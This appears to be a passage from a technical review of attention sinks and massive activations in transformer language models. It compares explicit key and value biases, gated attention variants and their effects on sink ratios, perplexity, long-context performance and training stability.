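Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ to every head of GPT-2. Every query can attend to this extra key, which belongs to no token. If $s_{ij}$ is the usual score of query $i$ for token $j$, the head's output becomes

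$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} v_j + e^{s'_i} v'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}, \qquad s'_i = \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

When the score $s'_i$ is much larger than the others, the head's output is close to $v'$ regardless of the text. The head therefore adds almost nothing if $v'$ is near zero, and a nearly constant vector otherwise.

The model with explicit biases, a standard GPT-2, and a GPT-2 whose input always started with an added sink token performed equally well by the end of training. The standard model and the one with the sink token had massive activations, but the model with explicit biases did not. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth instead of jumping.

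An added token can't replace explicit key and value biases because it is still part of the sequence. Its keys and values in every layer must come from one residual vector, so that vector must produce a strong key and a suitable value in many heads at once. Massive activations are one way to do this. With explicit biases, each head learns its key and value separately, so no token needs an unusual vector.

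The added value $v'$ could also have helped by supplying a constant. Gu and colleagues fixed $v'$ at zero in small models, and the sink still moved to the extra learned key, so the constant wasn't needed. A place to put unneeded attention was enough in these models, which also had no massive activations.

In one sense the sink remains in both experiments, because heads can still put most of their weight on something that adds little, though it is no longer a text token. Measuring attention to the first token would suggest that the sink is gone, although the head may be doing nearly the same computation.

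### Gating the head's output

Gated attention removes the need for this unused attention altogether. Qiu and colleagues multiply the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token's normalized vector $x_i$:

$$o'_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot o_i, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. When the gate is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

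An attention sink with a zero value has a similar effect, but its softmax weight also depends on every other token's logit, so it needs a larger logit gap in longer texts. A gate needs $t = -2.2$ to let through only 10% of the head's output, regardless of the text's length.

Qiu and colleagues tested many versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. They trained these models on 400 billion tokens. The average gate value in the table shows how much of the signal passes through, and the largest activation is an average of each layer's maximum:

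| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values, one per channel | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
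| Head output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Adding one gate per head lowered perplexity to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters, while adding 400 million parameters in feed-forward experts lowered it only to 5.964, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between the value and output matrices. That benefit is unrelated to sinks, so the lower perplexity is not evidence that sinks are harmful.

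The differences between the gates suggest that sinks let a model switch off individual heads depending on the input. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the model with this gate kept nearly all of its attention to the first token. A gate that is the same for every input can't turn a head on and off as needed. A gate shared by all heads can't switch one head off while leaving another on.

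Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B models. Gates that depend on the current vector reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% with one gate per channel and 6.4% with one per head, but only to 31.2% with a single gate per token shared by all heads. The ratio stayed between 41.3% and 44.3% with fixed gates. It was 41.1% with a gate based on position and 31.1% with one based on the token's original embedding. That embedding contains no information about the preceding text, so it can't fully determine whether a head's output is useful in that context.

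Two groups found that sinks nearly disappear only when each head can switch itself off in response to the current context. This is strong evidence that most sinks in standard models serve to switch heads off. It is also evidence against the explanation that the first token becomes a sink simply because every later token can see it, since every later token can see it in the gated models too.

### Does gating preserve sinks?

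*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* states that gating can remove massive activations while largely preserving attention sinks. The effect depends on where the gate is, so this need not contradict the sink ratio of 4.5%. With a gate on the values, the results of Qiu and colleagues partly support the claim, since the largest activation fell by 88% while attention to the first token fell only from 46.7% to 29.7%. They describe this gate as not reducing attention to the first token, which understates the drop.

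A gate on the values depends on the token that a head reads from, not on the token that the query comes from. It can make the first token's value close to zero in every layer without massive activations. But it can't reduce what a head writes for one query and leave it unchanged for another, so the head still needs to direct some queries to the sink. This fits the paper's theory, in which massive activations stop the sink from copying its content into other tokens. A value gate can take over that function, but it can't replace the sink.

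A gate on the head's output, calculated separately for each head and query, replaces both. The claim that gating preserves sinks is therefore wrong for this design, the one that reached 4.5% and 4.8%. The measure used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues covers the whole first half of the text, so the sink doesn't seem to have moved to another early token either.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a possible exception from a small pilot experiment. Adding a gate reduced the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 without reducing attention to the sink. Replacing the plain running sum over layers reduced this average from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the sink rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%. The experiment shows that the two measures can move separately, but it provides little evidence about models with strong massive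 activations, because the averages were below 100 even before the changes.

The type of sink could also matter. In the image models of Fesser and colleagues, gating led to more broadcast sinks. Adding a separate pathway for shared information then cut the number from 3.80 to 0.53 per image. If a language model relied on broadcast sinks, gating alone might preserve them. The low attention to the first token in the gated language models suggests that broadcast sinks are uncommon in those models, at least at that token.

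### Released models

Some released models already use these designs. The conference version of the gated attention paper states that Qwen3-Next uses the gate on the head's output. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, its first token can still receive substantial attention. The same paper warns that tokens could also act as sinks in gated models, and it recommends looking for any token or parameter with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

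A model with a learned sink therefore doesn't need a text token as a sink, but it can still learn to use one. In DeepSeek-V4, the learned sink and the first token may serve different heads, or both may absorb attention in the same head. Measuring only the attention to the learned sink would then underestimate how often heads are dormant.

Gating may also help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their range to 128,000 by changing the position encoding, without further training. On a long-context test, the gated and standard models scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens before the extension, and 58.8 and 31.7 at 128,000 tokens after it. The researchers suggest that standard models depend on sinks to adjust how they distribute attention, and that changing the position encoding disrupts this. They did not measure the sinks after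 the extension, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Why dispensable does not mean idle

A model trained with DynamicTanh, explicit biases or a gate has another way to do what massive activations do, so it never comes to depend on them as Llama 2 does. The retraining results therefore show that language models in general don't need massive activations, but not that these activations do nothing in the models that have them.

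Massive activations may serve to weaken the large gradients at the first token. If so, they may have shrunk in the V-scale model because V-scale was already partly weakening those gradients. In a standard model with 0.3 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient was typically 40.3 times the average for other early tokens. With V-scale, the ratio was 5.6.

Other results make it less likely that training needs massive activations to stay stable. Qiu and colleagues doubled the maximum learning rate for a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity in the standard model worsened from 7.42 to 9.20. At the doubled rate, it was 7.41 with sandwich normalization and 7.33 with a gate. In a longer run with larger batches, the standard model failed to train at this rate, while the gated one reached 7.08. Qiu and colleagues suggest that very large activations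 increase rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

Massive activations might both weaken the gradients at one token and make the arithmetic less precise. A gate would avoid the loss of precision and reduce the need for weaker gradients. Penalizing large activations in an otherwise standard model would test more directly whether they are useful, because it would remove them without supplying a replacement. If training then became less stable, or the model took longer to form sinks, massive activations would have a useful function that is not visible in the redesigned models.
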